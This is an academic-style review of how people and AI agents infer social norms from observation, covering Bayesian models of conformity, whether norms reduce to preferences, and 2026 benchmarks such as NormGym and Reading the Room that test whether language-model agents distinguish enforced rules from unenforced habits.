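The study compared two kinds of observer. One assumes that agents drink what they want. The other allows for conformity, which does influence the agents' behaviour. Both became less accurate as conformity grew stronger, but at conformity levels of 0.5 and 0.8, the observers with the correct theory did worse than those that ignored conformity.

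An observer who allows for conformity needs to know what norm the other agent is conforming to. It can't see the other agent's impression of the norm, so it substitutes its own. Suppose it believes that most people like to drink heavily, and it meets someone who prefers to drink moderately but is drinking heavily to fit in. It uses its belief both as its starting point and as the norm it thinks the drinker is following. It concludes that the drinker likes to drink heavily, and becomes surer of its belief. Observers of this kind ended up convinced that one group made up the whole population, but disagreed about which group it was. The naive observers also made many mistakes, but in all directions, so they continued to believe, correctly, that tastes varied.

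The result doesn't mean that observers should ignore conformity, because the damage came from assuming that everyone else sees the norm as they do. An observer that estimated each agent's impression of the norm separately might avoid this problem. The naive observers also benefited from a population with evenly spread tastes, since random errors look much like real variety. Chen and colleagues model what people commonly do and want, not what they approve of, and no agent in the simulation criticises another.

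Still, the model allows a third explanation of why the cafeteria's diners return their trays. None of them may privately care whether trays are returned, and each may return one only because the others seem to care. A traveller who concluded that the diners like clear tables would then be wrong. Whether this behaviour is a norm depends on the definition. It could be one under Bicchieri's, because each diner believes that the others expect it.

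### What the observer has to assume

A traveller who watches for long enough can find out how common a practice is, whether people keep to it when it is inconvenient or when they are alone, and how onlookers react when someone violates it. These observations can make a shared preference a less plausible explanation, since the preference would have to be strong, disappear in private, stop at the border and make people angry with strangers who act differently. But they can't rule it out without some assumptions about what preferences are like.

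The most important assumption is that strangers' tastes are largely independent of each other. In the traveller's first calculation, 80% of diners would return their trays under a norm and 30% would otherwise. If ten strangers in a row return theirs, the odds of a norm rise about 18,000-fold, because without a norm all ten would need unusual tastes. Now suppose she also allows a 5% chance that the whole country loves clear tables, in which case 80% would return their trays without any norm. She keeps her 50% belief in a norm and gives the remaining 45% to ordinary, mixed tastes. The ten returned trays nearly rule out mixed tastes, but the odds between a norm and a national love of clear tables stay at 10:1, because the return rate is 80% in both cases. Her belief in the norm therefore never rises above about 91%, however many more returned trays she sees.

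She based those odds on what she already knew about people, who generally dislike extra work and rarely have strong feelings about trays. A newcomer without human tastes, such as a robot, would need someone to supply that knowledge or would have to learn it from many other communities.

Learners also make assumptions about the people they watch. Oldenburg and Tan's agents assume that everyone else already knows the norms, which avoids the problem that the more sophisticated drinkers could not solve. But when all the agents are guessing, each one still treats the others as if they knew the norms.

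Unlike a learner that only watches, the traveller can leave her own tray on the table and see what happens. On the figures above, a scolding would be ten times more likely under a norm, and she wouldn't have to wait for someone else to break it. She can also ask. A diner who says "I don't mind, but people here would" tells her that a norm probably exists and that he doesn't share the taste, which she couldn't have learned from watching him carry his tray to the rack. He may be wrong about the others, just as the students were wrong to think everyone else enjoyed drinking.

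## Whether the modelled norms reduce to preferences

Suppose a waiter confirms to the traveller that the cafeteria has a norm about trays. She no longer has to infer the norm, but she can still ask whether it is anything more than a set of preferences, such as a shared wish to avoid other people's disapproval. Modelling the norm makes this question more precise, because the modeller has to decide where the norm enters the calculation.

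### The price of breaking a norm

In Oldenburg and Tan's norm-augmented Markov games, the norm enters as a deduction. For an act that would break a single norm, their formula comes down to:

adjusted reward = ordinary reward − (belief in the norm × violation cost)

Suppose an apple on a neighbour's land is worth 1 to an agent, and the violation cost for taking it is 3. If the agent's belief in the norm is 0.4, the expected cost is 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, which is more than the apple is worth, so the agent leaves it. If its belief is 0.2, the expected cost is 0.6 and it takes the apple. Its choice changes at a belief of one third.

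The agent therefore weighs the violation cost against the value of the apple, and will take an apple worth 4 even if it is certain of the norm. A modeller who wanted the agent to treat the norm as absolute could raise the cost to 300, but then the agent would leave an ordinary apple alone even if it thought there was only a 1% chance that the norm existed, because the expected cost would be 3. Oldenburg and Tan's experiments avoided this problem because their agents didn't use the full formula. Under thresholding, an agent ignores any norm it believes in at less than 95%, so it would take the apple whether its belief in the norm was 0.4 or 0.2.

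Different motives can also produce the same deduction. A second agent might have no violation cost but think that, if the norm exists, there is a 50% chance that someone will see the theft and impose a penalty of 6. At a belief of 0.4, its expected loss is 0.4 × 0.5 × 6, which is again 1.2, so it also walks on. An observer could tell the two agents apart only by changing the chance of being seen or the size of the penalty.

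### Whether the deduction is just another desire

Someone who thinks norms are preferences can point out that the adjusted reward is still a reward function. It gives each act a number, and the agent picks the act with the highest number. The agent weighs its preference for apples against its preference for not breaking norms, just as it weighs an apple against a long walk. Without a violation cost or the prospect of sanctions, believing in the norm would give the agent no direct reason to comply.

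This is right about motivation, but it doesn't show that the norm itself is a preference. Someone who hates getting wet takes an umbrella when she expects rain. The forecast gives her a reason to carry one only because she dislikes getting wet, but that doesn't make rain a preference. In the orchard, the violation cost corresponds to her dislike of getting wet, and the norm corresponds to the rain.

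The norm variable also behaves differently from a desire. The agents assume that one set of norms applies to everybody, so when one agent detours around a neighbour's apples, the learner changes what it expects of all the others. It would not do so if it found out that this agent dislikes those apples. Evidence can also change the learner's belief in a norm while its desires, both for apples and to avoid breaking norms, stay fixed. If it sees several agents taking the apples, its belief may drop from 0.4 to 0.2, and it will then take one itself.

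An agent that doesn't care about the norm can still learn it, and may find it useful. For example, if it expects its neighbours to stay off its land, it can safely leave its apples on the trees for later.

But the comparison with rain has a weakness, because a norm, unlike rain, depends on what people think. If everyone stopped believing in the norm and caring about it, it would no longer exist. So even if the norm isn't one of the *learner's* preferences, it might still consist of the group's beliefs and preferences.

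Oldenburg and Tan's formula leaves open whether norms reduce to preferences. In their framework, believing in a norm means believing that nearly everyone complies with it. An agent with a violation cost could therefore be merely a conformist that dislikes doing what others don't do. The formula has no term for anyone's opinion that others *ought* to comply.

### Representing, causing and justifying

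People who say that norms reduce to preferences may mean that a utility function can represent norms, that preferences cause them, or that preferences justify them. A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the other two.

The claim about representation is the easiest to defend, because a utility function can represent almost any consistent pattern of choice. A modeller can describe a vegetarian by assigning a utility penalty to eating meat, whether she is squeamish, has an allergy or thinks killing animals is wrong. The number measures how much it would take to change her behaviour, but not her reason for it.

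The causal claim is that norms arise or persist because of what people want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the psychologists John Thibaut and Harold Kelley, in which a couple repeatedly disagree about what to do together. They could bargain every time with threats and promises, but agreeing to take turns is less trouble, so their wants explain why they have the rule.

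Many other norms fit this pattern badly because they are harmful or widely unpopular. In *The Rules We Live By*, Bicchieri describes how a norm of wearing a veil could persist among women who mostly dislike it. Each woman believes that others expect her to wear one, and may take the other women's veils as a sign of deep religious conviction. Beliefs about other people's preferences, some of them false, would then sustain the norm.

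Justifying a norm by preferences means saying that it is good because it gives people what they want, regardless of how it arose. When companies agree not to undercut each other's prices, their preferences cause the rule, but it serves their customers badly. People who soak maize without knowing why follow a custom that is justified by their wish to stay healthy, though that wish probably didn't create it.

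### What silly rules add

Silly rules are a useful test because breaking one does nobody any direct material harm. If an Awá man puts bright feathers on his arrows, the other villagers have as much meat and free time as before. Someone who knew all their preferences for food, safety and leisure could not infer from these that arrows should have dark feathers. She would probably predict no such rule, since following and enforcing it takes effort.

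A defender of reduction could reply that people may want the system of rules even if they don't care about each rule's effects. One possible reason, based on simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, is that silly rules can help members of a group see whether enforcement still works. But a rule about hats would do this as well as a rule about feathers, so this benefit might explain why a group has some silly rules but not why it has a particular one.

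Another reply is that people come to dislike the violation itself. This is surely true of many rules, and a model that ignored it would make bad predictions. A villager who is disgusted by bright feathers has a real preference. But if she is disgusted because the feathers break the rule, a full description of her preference has to mention the rule, so the rule can't reduce to that preference. The Awá case is less simple because the Awá associate bright feathers with spirits and ancestors, and that belief might produce the disgust by itself.

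The orchard is a clearer example. None of the agents began with a preference about compass directions, yet in some runs they agreed not to move while facing east. Oldenburg and Tan think violation costs probably caused useless norms like this one. But every candidate prohibition had the same cost, so the cost can explain why the agents kept a rule once they believed in it, but not why the rule was about facing east. That depended largely on which rules they happened to try. A utility function can represent this norm, and the agents' aversion to breaking norms helps cause it, but nothing they want justifies it.

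Preferences may do more to justify a silly rule when it helps the group, but they also give the group a reason to choose silly rules that burden nobody. Someone who judges rules by how well they satisfy preferences should want to replace a ban on using the left hand with such a rule, even if she thinks the group needs some silly rules.

### Bicchieri's conditional preferences

In *The Rules We Live By*, Bicchieri accepts a form of reduction, calling a norm "a social construct reducible to the beliefs and desires" of the people who practise it. These are the conditional desires in her definition of a social norm, and they depend on what people believe others do and expect.

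Bicchieri and Sontuoso point out in *Game theoretic accounts of norms* that a utility function can include other people's welfare and still fail to capture conditional preferences. Someone who simply cares about her flatmates' comfort would clean the shared bathroom whatever they did, but many people clean it only as long as the others do.

Bicchieri illustrates her account with the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. A selfish player does better by defecting, whatever the other one does. Bicchieri's utility function changes this by subtracting a penalty when someone violates a norm of cooperation. The penalty is the largest loss that the violation causes to anyone except the violator, multiplied by a number *k*, which measures how sensitive the player is to the norm. With *k* = 2, one player's results are:

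| What the players do | Payoff | Utility with the norm |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 2 | 2 |
| She defects, the other cooperates | 4 | 0 |
| She cooperates, the other defects | 0 | −4 |
| Both defect | 1 | 1 |

In the second row, her defection lowers the other player's payoff by 2, so she loses 2 × 2 = 4. In the third row, she loses 4 as the victim, since people who are sensitive to a norm also mind when others harm them by breaking it. The last row has no penalty because the norm requires cooperation only with someone who cooperates.

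Her best choice now depends on how likely she thinks the other player is to cooperate. If that probability is *p*, her expected utility is 6*p* − 4 for cooperating and 1 − *p* for defecting, so she should cooperate if *p* is above 5/7, or about 71%. Two norm-sensitive players can settle into both cooperating or both defecting, and in either case neither would gain by switching alone.

Bicchieri also suggests a way to tell a norm follower from a kind person. The experimenter tells a player that the other player will move next and must do the opposite of whatever she does. She can then either defect and exploit the other player, which gives her 0 in the table, or cooperate and be exploited, which gives her −4. A kind person should accept being exploited if she doesn't lose too much by it, but someone who only follows the norm has no reason to.

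The formula doesn't work for silly rules. Its penalty depends on how much somebody else loses, and nobody loses any payoff when a person breaks a silly rule, so the penalty is zero however large *k* is. A modeller could count the onlookers' offence as a loss, but that would put the rule into the payoffs that are supposed to explain it. Bicchieri's idea of a conditional preference is more flexible, since people can prefer to follow a pointless dress code as long as others do and expect the same of them. However, she defines social norms only for situations that combine a conflict of interest with a chance of joint gain, and many silly rules don't obviously fit that definition.

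A more fundamental objection is that preferences can't explain the "ought" in a norm. Lahno argues in *Norms as Equilibria* that it seems impossible in principle to understand normativity fully within a traditional theory of rational choice. Bicchieri's own account shows why. She thinks some people comply because they fear punishment or want to please, but others comply because they accept other people's expectations as legitimate. She also argues that people feel guilty only about violating expectations they consider legitimate. But calling an expectation legitimate is already a normative judgement, so her account relies on beliefs that contain the "ought" preferences were supposed to explain.

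Daniel Hausman (2008), in *Fairness and Social Norms*, praises Bicchieri's theory of norms but criticises the way she builds their influence into preferences. He also argues that her theory can't explain the results of ultimatum games without an additional theory of fairness. In these games, one player proposes how to divide some money, and the other can reject the offer and leave both with nothing.

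According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Geoffrey Brennan and colleagues instead hold that a principle is a norm in a group when a significant proportion of members have normative attitudes that support it, and a significant proportion know this. Diners who return their trays only because the others seem to care could therefore have a norm by Bicchieri's definition but not by this one. Brennan and colleagues also think that norms allow people to hold each other accountable, which shared desires alone don't.

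### Rules as stored bargains

In *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025) connect norms to preferences mainly through how norms are justified. Contractualism is the view that people who want different things should act on the agreement they would reach under fair conditions. Working out that agreement is usually too slow, so Levine and colleagues propose that AI systems use shortcuts, as people do. One shortcut is to follow a rule, which can store the result of an earlier bargain so that nobody has to repeat it.

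They suggest defining the ideal bargain with a solution by the mathematician John Nash. It multiplies together each person's gain compared with having no agreement, and the best arrangement is the one with the highest product. If one plan for quiet hours gives two flatmates gains of 4 each, and another gives them 9 and 1, the products are 16 and 9, so the first plan wins even though the second has the larger total.

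The agent then has to decide how much to think about a case. A rule is quick to apply and works well in ordinary situations, but simulating a negotiation may be worth the effort in unusual ones. In one of their examples, a town bans noise after 10 p.m., but everyone within earshot has agreed to a late party on New Year's Eve. An agent that understood the rule as a stand-in for the neighbours' agreement would allow the party. Oldenburg and Tan's agents can break a norm when something else outweighs it, but they can't conclude that a norm doesn't apply when the people it protects have waived it.

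Levine and colleagues tested the idea by instructing language models to follow rules, simulate a bargain, or choose between the two methods. In 120 hard cases, the models had to break a common rule to reach the outcome that benefited everyone, for instance by opening a protected file that belonged to a colleague nobody could reach. Models that followed rules wrote little but often got these cases wrong. Models that simulated a bargain got nearly everything right but wrote the most, and those that chose between the methods were in between on both accuracy and length. Because the researchers wrote the cases themselves and used the contractualist ideal to decide the correct answers, the experiment shows that the models can apply the theory, but not that the theory's answers are right.

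The main difficulty is that a bargain depends on what each person would have without it. If two people divide 100 coins and would otherwise get nothing, Nash's solution gives them 50 each. If one of them would have 60 coins anyway, it gives that person 80 and the other 20. A rule that stores this bargain therefore preserves the initial inequality. Levine and colleagues exclude agreements that involve deception, manipulation or coercion, but people can start from very unequal positions without any of these.

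Many real rules also do not reflect a fair bargain. An agent that expected to find one could invent a respectable purpose for a discriminatory rule that served only the people who imposed it.

Silly rules pose the opposite problem, because an agent that bargains case by case may discard them too easily. If one man breaks a rule against bright feathers on a single arrow, nobody loses meat or time, so a simulated bargain over material interests would probably allow it. If the agent reasoned this way about every arrow, the rule would disappear, and people would lose any information it gave them about enforcement.

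Universalization, another shortcut that Levine and colleagues discuss, might prevent this. The agent would imagine what would happen if everyone acted the same way. But it would still have to know that the rule was useful, and it couldn't learn that from the arrows.

The link to preferences is also optional. Levine and colleagues measure mutual benefit by people's preferences or welfare, but say that much of their account would still hold under a different standard, such as principles that nobody could reasonably reject. A rule could then still store the result of an agreement, but it would no longer be justified by satisfying preferences.

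### Preferences as products of social learning

In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) start with a society and ask how its members come to want what they want, whereas the usual approach starts with individuals' wants and asks how they arrive at norms. Köster, who led the experiments on poisonous berries, is a co-author, and the group now counts that work among the reward-based theories it hopes to replace.

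The basic mechanism in this model is predictive pattern completion. A person has something like a large language model in the brain, trained on the surrounding culture. The person decides what to do by, in effect, predicting what someone like them would do in the situation and then doing it.

Leibo and colleagues give the example of Alice, who sees an apple and a banana. She remembers that she is hungry and that she likes apples, and the most likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she also remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save the apple for him, she will probably eat the banana. A memory that eating apples is forbidden would have a similar effect. Leibo and colleagues expect this memory to be stronger than that of Bob's request and to come to mind in many more situations.

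Alice's taste and the prohibition are both sentences in the same context, and the network combines them according to what it has learned, without assigning a value to the apple or a penalty for breaking the prohibition. Leibo and colleagues think that people infer even their own preferences, drawing on their memories, their identity and the groups they belong to. On this view, someone who says she is the kind of person who likes rock music is completing a pattern from her past rather than consulting a fixed utility function.

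Leibo and colleagues distinguish norms from preferences. They call behaviour normative when a widespread, conventional pattern of sanctions encourages it, and they treat sanctions more as information than as losses. If someone tells a friend that a prime minister behaved inappropriately, the friend learns something about how prime ministers should behave, even though the prime minister never hears the remark. With enough repetition, people follow a rule automatically, without having to recall it, as they do when they lower their voices indoors.

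Silly rules are easy to explain on this view, because a network can learn a pointless pattern as readily as a useful one. Leibo and colleagues cite research on the Hadza, who get most of their meat by bow hunting. The expert bow makers in the study didn't know about some of the trade-offs in bow design, and most justified their choices with comments such as "it is the Hadza way".

They also criticise inverse reinforcement learning for assuming that people's reward functions stay the same, which fails when, for example, someone moves from rock to electronic music. This is a fair criticism of the simpler methods, but it doesn't rule out reward functions in general. The norm-augmented reward already allows behaviour to change while desires stay fixed, and a modeller could let the desires change too.

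Leibo and colleagues argue for their theory mainly on the grounds that it is simpler than theories of rational choice, since it assumes only pattern completion rather than a drive to maximize utility and a list of what each person wants. But pattern completion explains human behaviour only after the network has learned from an enormous record of human culture, which is full of people's tastes and norms. A modeller who supplies that record therefore also supplies the preferences, though less visibly.

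They acknowledge that their theory explains less about how culture began, or how people develop before they acquire it. Preferences without norms seem most likely in these cases. A newborn, for example, wants milk before learning any norms. The theory therefore gives stronger support to the claim that society shapes adult tastes than to the claim that all preferences come from social learning.

Even the weaker claim matters for a learner that estimates norms and desires separately, as Tan and Ong's model does. A diner may like clear tables because people scolded him throughout his childhood for leaving his tray behind. The learner would be right to record this as a desire and predict that he will return his tray even in an empty room, but it would be wrong to predict the same desire in a visitor who grew up without the norm.

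## Whether current AI agents tell enforced rules from habits

Suppose everyone in a cafeteria returns their tray and leaves by the left-hand door. Diners scold anyone who abandons a tray, but nobody minds which door people use. A newcomer who copies both behaviours won't be scolded, but she has learned a rule that doesn't exist. If her bus stops on the right, she will walk further than she needs to.

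*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) proposes a practical way to tell enforced rules from habits. Anagnou and Salge count a shared pattern of behaviour as a norm only if the group's members maintain it through their reactions to each other. An experimenter can check this by removing the members' means of rewarding and punishing each other and seeing whether the pattern disappears. Animals in a dry landscape would keep drinking at the same water hole because thirst brings them there, so their shared behaviour is not a norm. A pattern that survives the test can still be a norm if enforcement established it earlier, since people internalise norms. Anagnou and Salge also require that a similar community could have settled on a different pattern. This excludes the race among trading firms to react ever faster, because competition pushes every such market in the same direction.

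A newcomer can notice which acts a community sanctions, even though it can't turn the sanctions off. In 2026, several research groups tested whether agents built on large language models notice this.

### Why the hidden rules are arbitrary

Language models are trained on a great deal of text about human manners, so a model that joins the back of a queue in a simulated shop may have learned the rule from that text or from the other customers. Researchers can largely exclude prior knowledge by inventing a rule that no real community has. They can also give the rule no purpose, so that the model cannot work it out by reasoning. A model might infer that nobody should block a fire exit, but not that people may walk only on even-numbered turns. Silly rules like this are useful for such tests whether or not they help to stabilise real groups.

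*SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) tested six models in simulated group chats with plausible norms, some of them in opposing pairs. One chat might require titles, for example, and another first names. Every model broke the formal norm more often than the informal one, by 27 to 44 percentage points. A model's existing habits can therefore affect the results, and a model that followed the informal norm may have learned nothing from the chat.

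Arbitrary rules make the test harder than many real situations. An agent new to a hospital can legitimately use what it knows about hospitals to narrow down the possible rules.

### Fifty rules in a simulated café

Li and colleagues built 50 arbitrary rules into NormGym, which they released in November 2026. The rules fall into four families:

- **Access** (12 rules) concerns where agents may go. One rule forbids leaving by the bottom door.
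- **Procedure** (11 rules) concerns how or when they may move. One rule makes them wait after every move.
- **Coordination** (16 rules) concerns queues, which may have to form a zigzag or a staircase.
- **Allocation** (11 rules) concerns who gets what. One rule assigns each shirt colour its own exit.

The newcomer enters a café, drawn as a grid, along with five to nine scripted agents. Its task has two parts, such as reaching the counter and then leaving. At each step it moves or waits, and writes down what it thinks the rule is and how confident it is. A red cross marks any agent that has just broken the rule. One of the scripted agents doesn't know the rule, so the newcomer can see others being sanctioned. Each part of the task earns 10 points and each violation deducts 20, so one violation cancels the reward for the whole task.

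After 200 steps, the researchers freeze the newcomer's belief and give it six new tasks, three in the café and three in an unfamiliar place such as a bank or a library. In every task, the shortest route breaks the rule. An agent could avoid violations by standing still, so the main measure is *joint success*, the share of tests in which the agent completes the whole task without a violation.

| Newcomer | Joint success in the café | Joint success elsewhere |
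|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Ministral 3 8B, the best of the small open models | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the rule | 90.7% | 88.7% |
| Best human performance | 88.0% | 88.0% |

GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate doubled when the researchers told it the rule, so its main difficulty was working out the rule rather than following it. Opus 5 succeeded in 67% of the café tests with queueing rules and GPT-5.6 Sol in 21%, but GPT-5.6 Sol did better on allocation.

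Li and colleagues wanted to check that people could solve the tests, and the human figure of 88% shows that they could. It doesn't establish how far the models are behind an ordinary person, because it reflects the best performance on each rule. The 50 participants each got two of 25 rules, so about four people attempted each rule, and the average person probably did worse than 88%.

Li and colleagues also trained ordinary reinforcement learning agents for a million steps each, using a new agent for each rule. The simpler of two designs completed every café task when violations and collisions carried no penalty. With the penalties, its task score fell to 11%, its joint success was 8%, and it spent more than half of its steps waiting. These agents have no separate variable for the norm, only a reward that drops when they break it. They seem to have learned that moving is dangerous rather than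 which moves the rule forbids. A different algorithm or more training might do better, so this is weak evidence against learning norms through rewards alone.

### Learning from one's own mistakes

The stronger language models' beliefs improved quickly over the first 50 steps but little after that, although the models kept breaking the rule and receiving sanctions. Their beliefs improved most after their own violations, less after they saw another agent's violation, and hardly at all after they saw agents comply. Most of the human participants said they had relied on watching others, or on a combination of that and their own experience.

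In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol came to believe that agents must not move within six squares of someone from another group. Over the next 56 steps, other agents made 173 such moves, and none received a red cross. The model kept this belief until one of its own moves was sanctioned.

One of those 173 moves should have refuted the belief, because NormGym marks every violation. Even on the assumption that the community overlooked nine violations in ten, the chance of all 173 going unpunished would be 0.9¹⁷³, or about 1 in 80 million. The model's memory held only the last ten steps in full, but at the rate it made these moves, those steps would have included about 30 of them.

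Some of the preference for first-hand evidence may come from how the models received information. The prompt described in text any sanction the newcomer received, and the newcomer's memory recorded it. Sanctions on other agents appeared as red crosses in the picture. A model that reads text better than images would therefore learn more from its own mistakes, even if it gave both kinds of evidence equal weight.

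Evidence from group chats is more encouraging. In Jacniacki and Bilski's study, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro broke a norm less often after their first mistake if they had seen more examples of others following it before that mistake. The correlations were modest (−0.33 and −0.24), and four open-weight models showed no such pattern. The norms were plausible, so the examples may have reminded the two models of a familiar style instead of teaching them a new rule.

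The models' final beliefs in NormGym also included rules that nobody enforced. Li and colleagues split each final belief into separate rules and had GPT-5.6 Sol grade them. Of the rules that Opus 5 stated, 43% were spurious and another 29% only repeated its instructions. In one case it correctly described a queue that bends to the left, but invented an exit route and several no-go areas. Joint success doesn't count invented rules as errors if the agent still finishes in time, so the model with the highest score had not necessarily learned to tell rules from habits. Oldenburg and Tan's newcomer in the orchard had a similar weakness.

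Training helped only slightly. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the rules and tested it on the other 17, always within the same family of rules. Its joint success rose from 0% to 13.7% (7 of 51 café tests, three per rule) when it practised both choosing permitted moves and judging whether other agents' moves broke the rule. Practising only judging raised its accuracy on that task from 53% to 80% but left its joint success at zero. After training, the model still learned almost nothing from watching others. The researchers didn't fine-tune a larger model, which might have gained more.

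### A debate that ignores outsiders

*Reading the Room*, by Wynn and colleagues, came out a month before NormGym, and Hadfield is a co-author of both. It places a weaker model, Gemma 3 4B, in a community of two language models that discuss hard multiple-choice questions and follow a hidden norm in how they write. The weaker model would benefit from seeing their reasoning. The others share their answers if its message follows the norm and reply "No response" if it doesn't.

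Some of the 48 norms require a symbol, a phrase or a certain number of paragraphs, and others require an invented word, such as "gramblix" at the start of every message. The newcomer mostly observes at first and participates more often as it works through 50 questions.

In the simplest version, the newcomer has only a memory of the last ten debates. It rarely followed the norm, even when the researchers used a much stronger Claude Sonnet model, and it answered fewer than 30% of the questions correctly. The researchers then added a *normative module*, a second language model that edits the newcomer's message before it goes out. They compared four designs:

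- **Direct Edit** makes the message resemble the others' messages, without stating a rule.
- **Infer + Edit** first writes down a rule, then applies it.
- **Contrastive** compares messages that follow the norm with those that drew a refusal.
- **Theory of Mind** estimates what each member believes the norm is.

The modules helped a great deal, but the results depended heavily on the model they used. With Gemma 4 31B, messages followed the norm 69% of the time on average, compared with about 35% for two smaller models. Direct Edit was the best design overall, at 61%. Imitation works well when the norm is the only unusual thing the others do.

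Wynn and colleagues conclude that a newcomer needs a dedicated mechanism for learning norms. But the newcomers they compare also receive different information. The memory-only newcomer is told to re-establish dialogue if the others stop engaging, but its instructions don't mention a norm. With three of the modules, the model is told that there is a norm to find, and with Direct Edit it is told to match the others' style.

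A hint of this kind can make a large difference by itself. *LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026) showed eight models a group chat whose members followed an unstated norm and asked each model for one reply. Claude Fable 5 complied in 47% of the 38 scenarios under an ordinary prompt, and in 82% when the prompt mentioned a possible repeated pattern or norm. Gemini 3.1 Pro improved from 37% to 84%, while GPT-5.5 hardly changed. Some models can therefore find a norm but often don't look for one without a hint. Failing to look can't explain the failures in NormGym, where the models had to state their belief about the norm at every step.

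Other failures in the debate had little to do with understanding norms. Models followed rules that required an exact count, such as using the word "line" twice, only 17% of the time, but a model could identify such a rule and still miscount. Li and colleagues measured this kind of failure by telling GPT-5.6 Sol the rule, while Wynn and colleagues report no equivalent check.

### Copying the quirks along with the norm

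Wynn and colleagues then gave individual community members quirks that nobody enforced. In one run, the norm was to include a lightning symbol, while the quirks were a star, the word "side" and the invented word "velmish". The Theory of Mind module identified the lightning symbol but wrote a rule that required all four.

Copying the quirks was common. The better a system followed the norm, the more it copied the quirks, and many systems copied quirks more often than they followed the norm. The modules that took refusals into account copied somewhat less. The measure probably overstates the problem a little, because it counts any message that contains at least one quirk, and a model might use the word "side" anyway.

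Copying everything is a reasonable policy for a newcomer that doesn't know which behaviour matters. A message with the lightning symbol, the star and "velmish" gets an answer whichever of them is the norm, and including all three takes almost no extra effort. But a newcomer that always includes all three will never find out which one it needs. To test the star, for example, it would have to leave it out and see whether it still gets an answer, as the traveller in the cafeteria could leave her own tray on the table. Wynn and colleagues suggest that future systems should reason about what would happen without each behaviour, which none of their four modules does systematically.

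The newcomer could also have ruled out some quirks by tracking which member did what, since a behaviour that only one member shows is unlikely to be a rule for everyone. This would have been hard for the Theory of Mind module, because it receives the members' messages without labels showing who wrote them.

To test whether the newcomer would copy less when copying left less room for anything else, the researchers limited its messages to 200 words and told it about the limit. They also gave the community longer quirks, such as opening with a Shakespearean sonnet, which takes about a hundred words, or setting out twelve numbered steps. Accuracy and norm-following both fell steeply for nearly every system, whereas a selective newcomer would have dropped the sonnet and kept the norm. With Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model, both fell by more than half.

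Wynn and colleagues take this as evidence that the models kept copying. They are probably right, but they infer the copying from the falls in accuracy and norm-following, which could also have happened because long, cluttered examples made the norm harder to find. The result also doesn't show that the models ignore the drawbacks of writing a sonnet. A model that mistakes the sonnet for the norm has a good reason to write one, because it predicts silence otherwise. Its mistake would then be in identifying the norm, and the word limit would only make that mistake more harmful.

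### How children treat useless steps

Wynn and colleagues contrast the models with children, who also copy actions that serve no purpose, a behavior psychologists call *over-imitation*. According to *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation*, researchers first observed it in three- and four-year-olds who watched someone get a reward out of a transparent puzzle box. The children could see that some steps did nothing, but they copied them anyway. Chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans skip such steps.

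One explanation is that children take the useless step to be a norm. Keupp, Behne and Rakoczy (2018) describe a common version of the experiment in which a puppet takes a turn after the child. Most children perform the useless step, and they often criticise the puppet for leaving it out.

Some evidence suggests that children copy selectively. Keupp, Bancken and colleagues (2016), in *Rational over-imitation*, found that preschoolers considered material costs when deciding whether to copy useless actions. Evans and colleagues (2018) varied how many demonstrators performed a useless action in front of four- to six-year-olds. The children tended to copy the majority unless the majority's method included the useless action.

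Other studies found less selectivity. In an experiment by Zhao and colleagues (2023), children who understood the goal as building a tower prioritized the tower and gave up a significant part of their reward. *Groups' Actions Trump Injunctive Reaction in an Incidental Observation by Young Children* mentions cases where children performed redundant actions even though experimenters had told them not to and offered them an incentive. *Social Learning in the Real-World* reports that both adults and children copied irrelevant actions at high rates when they didn't know they were in an experiment.

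The difference between children and language models is therefore smaller than *Reading the Room* suggests. Children sometimes drop a useless action when doing it means giving up something they want, but this doesn't mean they have recognised it as a mere habit. A child may think the action is required and still decide that it isn't worth giving up a marshmallow for. The children who criticise the puppet make much the same error as the modules, since they treat something one person did as a rule for everyone.

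Anagnou and Salge object more generally to judging machines by human abilities. They argue that groups of AI agents might sustain norms in other ways, which researchers would miss if they looked for human-like psychology. This is a fair point about how norms arise among machines, but it matters less for a machine that joins a human community, where people will judge it by whether it follows their rules.

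### Why the two distractor tests disagree

Li and colleagues also tested whether an unenforced habit could mislead a model, and reached a more favourable conclusion. They took eight rules that GPT-5.6 Sol had solved perfectly and gave all the scripted agents a habit unrelated to the rule. The agents all left by the same door for rules about movement, and paused after every move for rules about access or allocation. No agent was sanctioned for departing from the habit.

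GPT-5.6 Sol kept its perfect score on six of the eight rules and never mistook the habit for the rule. It did worse on the two rules that forbid a particular door. In one of these cases, it attributed the pauses to agents queueing and giving way to each other, and missed the rule about the door.

The studies are less contradictory than they look, because the tests differ in several ways:

| | NormGym | *Reading the Room* |
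|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemma 3 4B, with Gemma 4 31B, Qwen3 8B or GPT-5 Nano as its editor |
| Sanction | A red cross on the offender, straight after the forbidden move | "No response." to a whole message |
| Distractor | One habit that all the other agents share | Several quirks of individual agents |
| Evidence of confusion | A failed test, or a wrong belief | A message that contains a quirk |

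GPT-5.6 Sol is a much stronger model than those in the debate, which may explain a good deal of the difference. The sanctions in its experiment were also clearer. A red cross marks a single move, and the newcomer can see it on other agents too. In the debate, only the newcomer gets refusals, and a refusal could be about any feature of a message up to 200 words long. Jacniacki and Bilski found that clarity also matters in group chats, where models corrected themselves after 80% of direct complaints but only 61% of mocking imitations.

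The number and type of distractors also matter. A newcomer in the debate had to rule out several quirks drawn from the same list as the norms, so a star and a lightning symbol would look like equally good candidates. NormGym had only one habit, usually a different kind of behaviour from the rule. But every agent in the café shared that habit, so the newcomer couldn't dismiss it as one agent's quirk.

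The choice of rules favoured GPT-5.6 Sol. The model had already mastered all eight, so the test shows only that a habit seldom disrupts learning that would otherwise succeed. The model may be more likely to adopt a false pattern when learning the many rules it finds difficult, which the test left out. None of the eight concerned queues, the family of rules on which it did worst.

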